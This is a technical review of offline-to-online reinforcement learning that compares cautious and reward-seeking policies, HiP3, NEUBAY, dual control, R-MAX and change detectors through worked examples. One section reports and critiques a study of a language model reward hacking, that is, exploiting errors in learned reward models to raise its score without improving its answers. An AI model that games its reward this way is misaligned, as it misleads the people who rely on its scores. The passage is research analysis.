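*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) postpones the choice of policy until the agent is live. Its method, HiP3 (Hierarchical Pareto Policy Pool), uses recorded data to train a range of policies, from bold ones that pursue predicted reward to cautious ones that avoid uncertainty. The paper calls the bold ones "optimistic", but this report calls them reward-seeking because they get no bonus for uncertainty.

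An experiment with two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper, motivated the design. The datasets came either from random actions or from the training history of a partly trained agent. For each dataset, the researchers picked one bold and one cautious policy and trained each for another 100,000 live steps, once on the original task and once on an altered one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different reward weights. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

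| Robot and records | Original: bold | Original: cautious | Altered: bold | Altered: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Cheetah, training history | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, training history | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The cautious policy always scored higher on the original task, while the bold one always scored higher on the altered task, once by only 1.5 points. The proposed explanation is that boldness helps the agent explore beyond its records, while caution keeps it where the model is reliable. That doesn't explain why three of the four bold policies scored higher on the altered task, which was meant to be harder, than on the original. The table has no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the reversal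 is large enough in most rows that choosing a penalty in advance looks risky.

### Training the pool

HiP3 gives each policy two scores, its predicted return and its certainty, which is the sum over the run of

û(s, a) = exp( −u(s, a)/κ )

with later steps counting for less and κ = 1.5. For u it uses the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble, so part of what the cautious policies avoid is noise.

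Training one policy for each of several values of λ would be simpler, but it can miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies have scores for return and certainty of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None of them is worse than another on both scores. But the middle policy never has the highest weighted average, because its average is always 4 and one of the others always averages at least 5.

HiP3 therefore sets five target ratios of return to certainty, from 9:1 to 1:9, and trains a policy for each with an algorithm called MOSAIC. If a policy's scores are too far from the target ratio, MOSAIC improves whichever score is too low. Once the ratio is right, it searches for a change to the policy that lowers neither score and keeps the ratio on target. It then shifts each target slightly in both directions and trains a little further, which adds neighbouring policies to the pool. The pool holds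 up to 100 policies, with preference for those that no other policy beats on both scores. The whole process has a budget of one million training steps.

### Choosing a policy at each live step

Before live training starts, HiP3 runs every policy in the pool once on the new task, for at most 500 steps, and keeps the best five. A contextual bandit, a learner that picks an option according to the current situation, then selects one of the five at every step. For policy k in state s, a list of numbers describing the robot, it calculates

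score = θₖ · s + ω √( sᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ s ), with θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹ bₖ

The first term estimates the reward from using policy k in that state. The second is a bonus for policies the bandit has seldom tried in similar states, much like the exploration term in UCT. Aₖ starts as the identity matrix and bₖ as zero. After the chosen policy acts and earns reward r, the bandit adds 0.05 s sᵀ to that policy's Aₖ and 0.05 r s to its bₖ.

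In this example, ω = 1 and the state is a single number that always equals 1. A cautious policy with an average reward of 0.6 over 100 steps has A = 6 and b = 3, so it scores 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91. A bold policy with an average reward of 0.8 over 20 steps scores 0.4 + 0.71 = 1.11, so the bandit picks it. If the bold policy's average then falls to 0.3 over 100 steps, its score drops to 0.66 and the bandit switches to the cautious policy.

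After each step, HiP3 trains only the policy that acted, using real data and short imagined rollouts. The description of this stage includes no uncertainty penalty, so any remaining caution comes from offline training.

HiP3's bandit shifts between bolder and more cautious policies according to the rewards it observes, without using a switching threshold or the model's uncertainty. This avoids relying on biased uncertainty estimates, but the agent has to make a bad choice and receive the poor reward before it can learn from it. The bandit also counts only the immediate reward. If a bold policy leads a robot onto thin ice and a cautious one is in control when the ice breaks, the bandit attributes the loss to the cautious policy. Further training of the policies does take later rewards into account, which should reduce the damage.

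### HiP3's scores and ablations

The main tests used twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, covering the cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. After offline training, each agent had 100,000 live steps. MBPO, which also uses a world model, learned from the live steps alone, without offline training.

| Task | HiP3 | MBPO | Cal-QL | AWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
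| Original, average of 12 | 88.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| Altered, average of 12 | 77.3 | 59.4 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

HiP3 had the best score on seven of the original tasks and nine of the altered ones. With even stronger gravity and larger reward changes, it averaged 66.1 on six datasets, compared with 52.9 for the best rival. It did worst relative to the other methods on the original tasks when the data included expert runs, where copying the expert is hard to improve on because the task hasn't changed. It lost on all three robots there, scoring 79 on the walker while Cal-QL scored 110.

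The pretrained rivals in the table don't use world models, so they may simply need more live data. A policy trained with a fixed MOPO penalty and then trained further with MBPO would have been a better comparison, but the paper reports only how far such a policy's performance dropped at the start of live training, not its final scores. The ablations come closer. These are averages over four of the altered tasks, with the single-policy figure calculated from the published results for each task:

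| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full HiP3 | 82.1 |
| Ranking the pool from records instead of live runs | 78.4 |
| One policy instead of a pool | 73.7 |
| Five policies trained with fixed weights | 62.6 |
| World model trained for less time | 39.2 |

A single policy did better than a bandit with five fixed-weight policies, so having several policies is not enough, perhaps because each of the five got only a fifth of the training. The fixed-weight version also had no larger pool to choose its five from, so its deficit doesn't come entirely from the weights. The full method beat the single policy on all twelve altered tasks, by 13 points on average, but the single policy's results came from only three runs per task and varied a lot between runs. The biggest loss came from a poorly trained model, which choosing among policies could not fix.

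Ranking 100 policies live, at up to 500 steps each, can take 50,000 steps that are not counted in the stated budget of 100,000. Ranking them from the records avoids these extra steps and loses less than 4 points.

On average, the bandit used its most frequently selected policy for 42% of the steps on the altered tasks, so it kept switching between policies. These figures don't distinguish bold policies from cautious ones, so they aren't evidence that the agent became less cautious as it learned.

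Performance also dropped at the start of live training, by 7.9 points on average in four original tasks and 12.7 in the altered versions. Half of the runs needed about 12,000 steps or more to recover, and the slowest needed 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period, as SOOPER does with its conservative policy.

### Training without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, object to the penalty itself. In their simplest example, an agent can pull either of two levers 100 times. The records contain 1,000 pulls of the first lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and none of the second. For an ensemble trained on these records, uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second lever, so an agent with a large enough penalty never pulls it. An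 agent that averages over the ensemble tries the second lever briefly, then uses the better one. If it makes five trial pulls and the second lever almost never gives a reward, it gets about 2.5 less than the 50 it could expect from the first lever alone. If the second lever almost always gives a reward, it gets about 49 more. The comparison would change if one pull could destroy the agent.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends this idea to robots by approximating Bayes-adaptive planning with 100 neural networks. As in root sampling, each imagined run uses one randomly chosen network. The policy has a memory of the run so far, so it can learn to infer which network is generating the run and adjust. In live use its weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through this memory.

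Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate values, and Ni and colleagues trace much of this to short imagined runs. A run of H steps gives the training target

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q

where Q is the agent's own estimate of everything that happens afterwards. If γ = 0.99 and Q is 100 too high, the target is 95 too high after 5 steps but only 13 too high after 200. MOPO typically imagines one to five steps, so it needs the penalty to keep Q under control. NEUBAY often imagines between 64 and 512.

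Prediction errors build up over long simulated runs, so NEUBAY stops a run when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It then adds Q, its estimate of future reward from that point, rather than a large penalty as MOReL does, and continues training. It also normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step.

On D4RL's locomotion tasks, lowering the stopping threshold from the maximum across the recorded steps to the 90th percentile cut the average score from 80.1 to 22.5. Stopping earlier made the agent rely on its inflated value estimates, although in most settings it is the more cautious choice.

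| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The competing methods in the last column are all pessimistic, and each has a higher average than NEUBAY. But NEUBAY set new records on seven of the 33 datasets, three by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on five of the eleven datasets with poor behaviour and on five of the seven with middling behaviour and reasonable variety.

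NEUBAY did badly on the fifteen narrow datasets, where the recorded behaviour was decent but repetitive. These were the D4RL "medium" sets, the better NeoRL sets, one set of human demonstrations and five of the six mazes, among others. It was among the best on only three of them. On the medium hopper data, NEUBAY scored 54, while the best rival scored 111. Adding a penalty raised its score to 106, so the lack of pessimism was the problem there. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even a small penalty cut its average score from 43 to 5. Ni and colleagues blame the mazes' difficult physics and rare rewards.

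It is less clear whether NEUBAY benefits from adapting during live use. A version without memory scored 4 points lower than the full version on D4RL locomotion (75.8) but 2 points higher on NeoRL (66.8). Most of these tests take place in the environment that produced the records, where there may be little to adapt to. Altered tasks like those in the HiP3 experiments would test adaptation better. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. This uses information that a purely offline agent wouldn't have, as did the choice of λ for the walking robots.

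Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalize the objection in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to improve. A very conservative policy gives untried actions almost no probability, so later training is unlikely to discover that one of them is good. The results on HiP3's altered tasks support this argument, but those on its original tasks don't, because the cautious policies learned better there.

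### Caution and a learned reward

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports a related problem in language models, involving a learned reward model, which scores the quality of an answer, rather than a world model. An agent can exploit errors in either kind of model. Exploiting errors in a reward model is called reward hacking, and it raises the score without really improving the answers.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of AI-generated preferences between pairs of answers. A coefficient β controlled how close the model stayed to its starting behaviour. They then trained it further on its own new answers to school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward. To measure damage, they divided both this score and the share of correct answers by their initial values, then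 added up the amounts by which the score exceeded the share. The total was 31 at the lowest β, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest.

The evidence is weak. It covers only three values of β and one family of models, and for most of the training the gap was negative, meaning the normalised score was below the normalised accuracy. This is the opposite of reward hacking, and the damage measure does not count it. At the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million. This could happen if the model got every problem in the first batch wrong, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about 0.0000001.

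Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves it more likely to exploit the reward models. But the measured variety before live training was almost the same at all three levels of β, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should rise with β. The same β set the strength of a second penalty during live training, which pulled each model back towards its own starting point. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of a stronger penalty later. Giving all three models the same penalty in the live phase would have separated the two.

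## The cost of switching too early, too late or never

An agent that stays cautious too long loses a little reward on every run, while one that drops its caution too soon can lose a great deal at once. Both losses are easy to measure in Ganguly and Křetínský's crawl-or-sprint bridge. Crawling across is always worth 80, while sprinting is worth 99 in benign conditions and −1,001 in adverse ones, where the agent falls.

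If p is the agent's belief that conditions are benign, the average gain from sprinting instead of crawling is

99p − 1,001(1 − p) − 80 = 1,100p − 1,081

The expected gain from sprinting instead of crawling is −91 at p = 0.90 and +8 at p = 0.99, and it crosses zero at the threshold given earlier, about 0.983. A mistaken sprint loses 1,081 and a mistaken crawl loses 19, so sprinting is the better choice only when the odds of benign conditions are better than 1,081 to 19, or about 57 to 1.

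Each new signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is in benign conditions than in adverse ones. Starting from even odds, the agent needs six favourable signals if the ratio is 2, as before, but 23 if it is 1.2. Real signals are mixed, so the wait is usually longer. If two thirds of signals are favourable in benign conditions and one third in adverse ones, an unfavourable signal halves the odds. In benign conditions, the agent then needs 18 signals on average before the favourable ones outnumber the unfavourable ones by six. With a ratio of 1.2, it needs a lead of 23, which takes about 253 signals on average.

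A threshold this high also requires an accurate belief. Suppose conditions are benign in only 95% of the cases where the agent's belief is 0.99. Sprinting then loses 36 on average instead of gaining 8.

The right threshold depends on the payoffs. If a fall were worth −101 instead of −1,001, the agent should sprint at any belief above 0.905. ADA-MCTS's fixed limits and a conformal threshold would stay the same, because they don't take the payoffs into account. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 72 papers, counts an outcome as an "exploration risk" if the agent's confidence is below one limit and the outcome's value is below another. This definition takes some account of the payoffs, but it could treat a fall worth −101 the same as one worth −1,001.

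### The threshold for many crossings

The threshold of 0.983 is right for a single crossing. If the agent will cross many times, its first sprint also shows whether conditions are benign, which is useful for later crossings.

Suppose conditions never change, the agent starts at even odds, and it gets one signal with a ratio of 2 after each crossing. It crawls until favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by k, then sprints. If it falls, it recovers and crawls from then on. In benign conditions, it takes 3k crossings on average to reach a lead of k, and it loses 19 on each. In adverse conditions, it reaches that lead with probability 1/2ᵏ, and loses 1,081 if it does.

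| Lead needed | Belief on reaching it | Loss if benign | Chance of a fall if adverse | Loss if adverse | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 1,081 | 541 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 114 | 25% | 270 | 192 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 228 | 6% | 68 | 148 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 342 | 1.6% | 17 | 179 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 456 | 0.4% | 4 | 230 |

The best lead is four, so the agent should sprint at a belief of about 0.94. A moderate delay does little harm, since waiting for a lead of six loses only 31 more. Sprinting immediately loses 393 more. An agent that never switches loses 9.5 per crossing on average, so after 57 crossings it has lost as much as one that sprinted immediately.

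The best lead also depends on whether the agent can recover. If the loss from a fall were about 9,000, for example because the agent also missed its next 99 crossings, the best lead would be seven, which corresponds to a belief of 0.992.

### Caution that prevents learning

In that calculation, the agent gets its signals from outside, perhaps from a wind gauge. Without them, it can learn only from its own crossings. It learns nothing about the conditions when it crawls, so its belief never changes. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.9 crawls forever, even if conditions are benign.

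Ganguly and Křetínský's convergence theorem doesn't cover such an agent. Their planner looks ahead to later beliefs, but in this example every run ends after one crossing, so information gained on the way has no further use.

A test can free the agent from this trap. Suppose the test is harmless and always reveals the conditions. At even odds, it lets the agent sprint half the time and gain 19 each time, or 9.5 per trip on average. A test with a penalty of c is therefore worthwhile if the number of trips exceeds c/9.5, which is 20 trips for a penalty of 190. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that it can sprint, it gains 17.1 per trip on average, so 12 trips are enough.

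A sprint is also a perfect test, but it can end in a fall. At even odds its expected loss is 540.5, so if the agent can recover from a fall, it comes out ahead on average from the 57th trip. If a fall ends all later trips, a sprint at even odds is never worthwhile, because the agent risks losing 80 per trip to gain 19.

A planner also has to evaluate weak tests as a series, because a single result may not change what the agent does. At even odds, one favourable result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the belief to only 0.67, and the agent still crawls. A planner that evaluates the tests one at a time finds no benefit in any of them and runs none, although six might be enough.

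Wen and Wang (2026), in *D-World*, observed the same trap in a two-armed robot. In their system, a language model writes a simulation of the scene, plans in it, and corrects it after each movement. Progress sometimes stalled because the robot kept taking new camera views or small steps that avoided the contact it was unsure about. Wen and Wang prove that a probe saves time on average if

q < 1 − C_probe/C_fail

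where q is the chance that the risky movement would succeed without a probe, C_probe is the time needed to probe and update the simulation, and C_fail is the time lost through a failure.

Probing is worthwhile more often when the robot can learn from the result quickly. In one run with a towel, rebuilding the simulation took about 20 minutes. Suppose a failure wastes an hour and the probe itself takes five minutes. If the robot has to rebuild the simulation after the probe, probing is worthwhile only when q is below 0.58. If it can make a quick correction instead, that threshold rises to about 0.92.

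The formula assumes that the risky movement always succeeds after the probe. This is reasonable when the problem is a wrong measurement, as when the robot failed to lift a slice of bread because the simulation made it too thick. The assumption doesn't fit the bridge, where a test can reveal adverse conditions but not change them. Wen and Wang tried the system on only two tasks and didn't compare it with other systems, so they haven't measured how much time probing saves.

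### Caution and probing in control theory

Control theorists have known for decades that caution can stop an agent from learning. In the early 1960s, Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for actions that both steer a system and provide information about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) connects this idea to Bayes-adaptive planning and gives a small example of caution preventing learning.

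In a simplified version, a robot is x metres from its target. A push of size u moves it bu metres closer, plus some noise with variance Q. The robot's estimate of b has mean μ and variance σ². If it wants to minimise its expected squared distance from the target after one push, and pushing is free, it should choose

u = μx / (μ² + σ²)

After the push, its uncertainty about b becomes

new σ² = σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q)

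With x = 1, μ = 1, Q = 1 and σ² = 99, the cautious push is only 0.01, and the variance falls from 99 to 98. A push of 1, which would be right if b were exactly 1, would reduce the variance to 0.99 but raise the expected squared distance from about 1 to 99, not counting the noise. A compromise push of 0.1 would halve the variance and raise the expected squared distance to only 1.8.

As σ² grows, the cautious push shrinks towards zero, and the robot neither moves nor learns. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious formula is optimal when only one step remains. A controller has to plan at least two steps ahead to account for any benefit from probing.

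Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the objective that their controller minimises into separate terms for caution and probing. In their example, the caution term rises with the size of the first action, because a larger action with an uncertain effect makes the outcome less predictable. The probing term falls, because a larger action provides more information for later decisions.

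Researchers simulated seven versions of a two-step problem, with 10,000 runs for each first action they tried. In one version, the estimate of b, the effect of the controller's action on the system, was zero, so the controller didn't know which way its action would push the system. Four controllers did nothing at the first step and had an average cost of 24.10. The controller with a probing term had a cost of 18.70, and the best possible first action gave 17.60.

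In the other six versions, a simpler cautious controller did slightly better than the one with a probing term. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since the actions the cautious controller had to take anyway provided information. Deliberate probing therefore matters most when the cautious action is uninformative, like crawling on the bridge.

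Ritschel's (2026) lecture slides, *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, describe cautious control as useful for systems whose parameters hardly change but unsuitable for systems whose parameters vary over time. They list remedies including a minimum size for each action, a limit on uncertainty, a reward for learning and an added test signal. Small test actions are useful if the harm they can do is also small. The agent on the bridge has no small version of sprinting to try, so it needs a separate test.

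### Treating the unknown as good

An agent can also avoid the trap by assuming the best about anything it hasn't tried. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents an algorithm that does this, the opposite of how ADA-MCTS treats unfamiliar transitions. R-MAX initially marks every state-action pair as unknown. Its model assumes that an unknown action earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent earns that reward forever. The agent plans with this model and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, K₁, it marks the pair as known, replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

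Under this rule, the agent always either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of reaching something unknown and learning from it, so on the bridge it can't crawl forever without trying to sprint. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent gets close to the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

However, R-MAX may have to fall several times before it stops. If conditions are adverse and K₁ is 5, the agent falls five times before it marks sprinting as known, which costs 5,405 compared with crawling. The K₁ in the proof is far larger. It is at least

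(4NTR_max/ε)³

where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R_max the highest reward and ε the allowed error. With 16 states, a horizon of 10, rewards of up to 1 and an error of 0.1, K₁ is about 260 billion. A practical version would need a much smaller number and would lose the guarantee.

Like other optimistic methods, R-MAX relies on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can get from any state to any other.

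### Noticing that conditions have changed

R-MAX never changes a state-action pair from known back to unknown, so if the environment changes, the agent keeps planning with outdated frequencies. A Bayesian agent that assumes fixed conditions has a similar problem. Suppose it has seen 30 more favourable signals than unfavourable ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, which puts the odds of favourable conditions at about a billion to one. If conditions then turn adverse, that lead has to shrink by 25 before the agent returns to crawling. This takes about 75 signals on average, and an agent on the bridge would probably fall before then. The delay increases with how long conditions were favourable before the change.

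An agent that allows for change can't become so confident. If conditions turn adverse with probability 0.01 before each crossing, then after a successful sprint the agent's belief that conditions will be favourable for the next crossing is 0.99. If the probability of turning adverse is above 0.0173, past success can never justify another sprint without a new favourable signal.

When the probability of a change is unknown, an agent can use a change detector. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, describe several, including CUSUM (cumulative sum), which calculates

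W = max over k of Σ ln( P_new / P_old )

The sum runs over the observations from time k to the present. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of each observation before and after the suspected change. The maximum picks out the recent period that most favours a change, so a long run of earlier good signals doesn't hide the change. The detector raises an alarm when W crosses a threshold.

With signals like those on the bridge, W depends on the lead of unfavourable signals over favourable ones in that period. An alarm set at a lead of three detects a change after about 6 signals on average, but it also raises a false alarm about every 33 signals. With a lead of six, false alarms occur about every 360 signals, but detection takes about 15.

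In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) choose the switching time by weighing the penalty for each step of false alarm against the penalty for each step of delay. For a simplified version of this problem, they prove that the best threshold depends on the system's current state. On the bridge, the penalty per crossing is 19 for a false alarm and 1,081 for a delay, which favours a sensitive detector. But with only one signal per crossing, even a delay of 6 signals is too long, because the first sprint in adverse conditions ends in a fall. A detector is more useful when many signals arrive between crossings or when damage builds up gradually.

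The agent's behaviour also affects how quickly it can detect a change, because the actions that earn the most reward may reveal little. Banerjee and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. Below the lower one, the agent follows its usual policy. Between the two, it takes the actions that best distinguish the old model from the new one. Above the upper one, it adopts the policy for the new model.

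Banerjee and colleagues compared switching with one threshold and with two in a simulated warehouse where customer demand changes once. In one setting, an agent that knew the time of the change had an average cost of 4,229. The average cost was 5,678 with one threshold and 5,051 with two, so the second threshold removed about 43% of the extra cost relative to that agent. Two thresholds also did better than one in the other five settings. However, both methods used old and new models that were known in advance, and the researchers tuned the thresholds for the lowest cost.

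### Returning to caution without getting stuck

If a false alarm sends an agent with no outside signals back to crawling, the agent is in the original trap again. *DARLING* (2026) forces its learning agent to probe at regular intervals and restarts learning after an alarm. On the bridge, a forced sprint every 100 crossings would lose the agent about 11 per crossing while conditions stayed adverse. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the loss from this kind of method into losses from forced exploration, delay in detecting changes, and relearning after a restart. Less probing reduces the first loss but tends to increase the second.

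The proof in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) also requires enough time between changes for the detector to raise its alarm and the agent to complete a period of exploration. If conditions changed faster, the agent would mix data from before and after a change.

Frequent switching is also a problem. Suppose again that conditions turn adverse with probability 0.01 before each crossing, and that the agent then receives one signal before it chooses. After a successful sprint, an unfavourable signal lowers its belief that conditions are benign from 0.99 to 0.980, just below the threshold of 0.983, so it crawls. A third of signals are unfavourable even in benign conditions, so the agent would keep changing between crawling and sprinting. This would be the right behaviour if changing gait carried no penalty, but with a penalty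 of 10 per change, the agent loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of about 3.

A lower threshold for returning to caution prevents this. The agent could start sprinting above 0.983 but return to crawling only below 0.975. It would keep sprinting after one unfavourable signal, but two unfavourable signals before the same crossing would lower its belief to 0.961 and make it crawl. Control engineers call this gap hysteresis. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) mentions its use when a supervisor replaces controllers that perform badly. In *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (2021), the controller instead stays in its fallback mode for an extended period, which prevents the oscillation that frequent switching can cause.

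The gap between the thresholds for sprinting and for returning to a crawl has to suit the payoffs. At a belief of 0.975, sprinting loses 8.5 on average compared with crawling, which is less than the penalty of 10 for changing gait. With a return threshold of 0.90, the agent would accept losses of up to 91 per crossing to avoid that penalty. Raising the threshold for sprinting would be a safer way to create the gap, but there is little room to do so. Even if every signal is favourable, a crawling agent's belief levels off at 0.9899 because conditions might change before each crossing, so an agent that waited for 0.99 would never sprint again.
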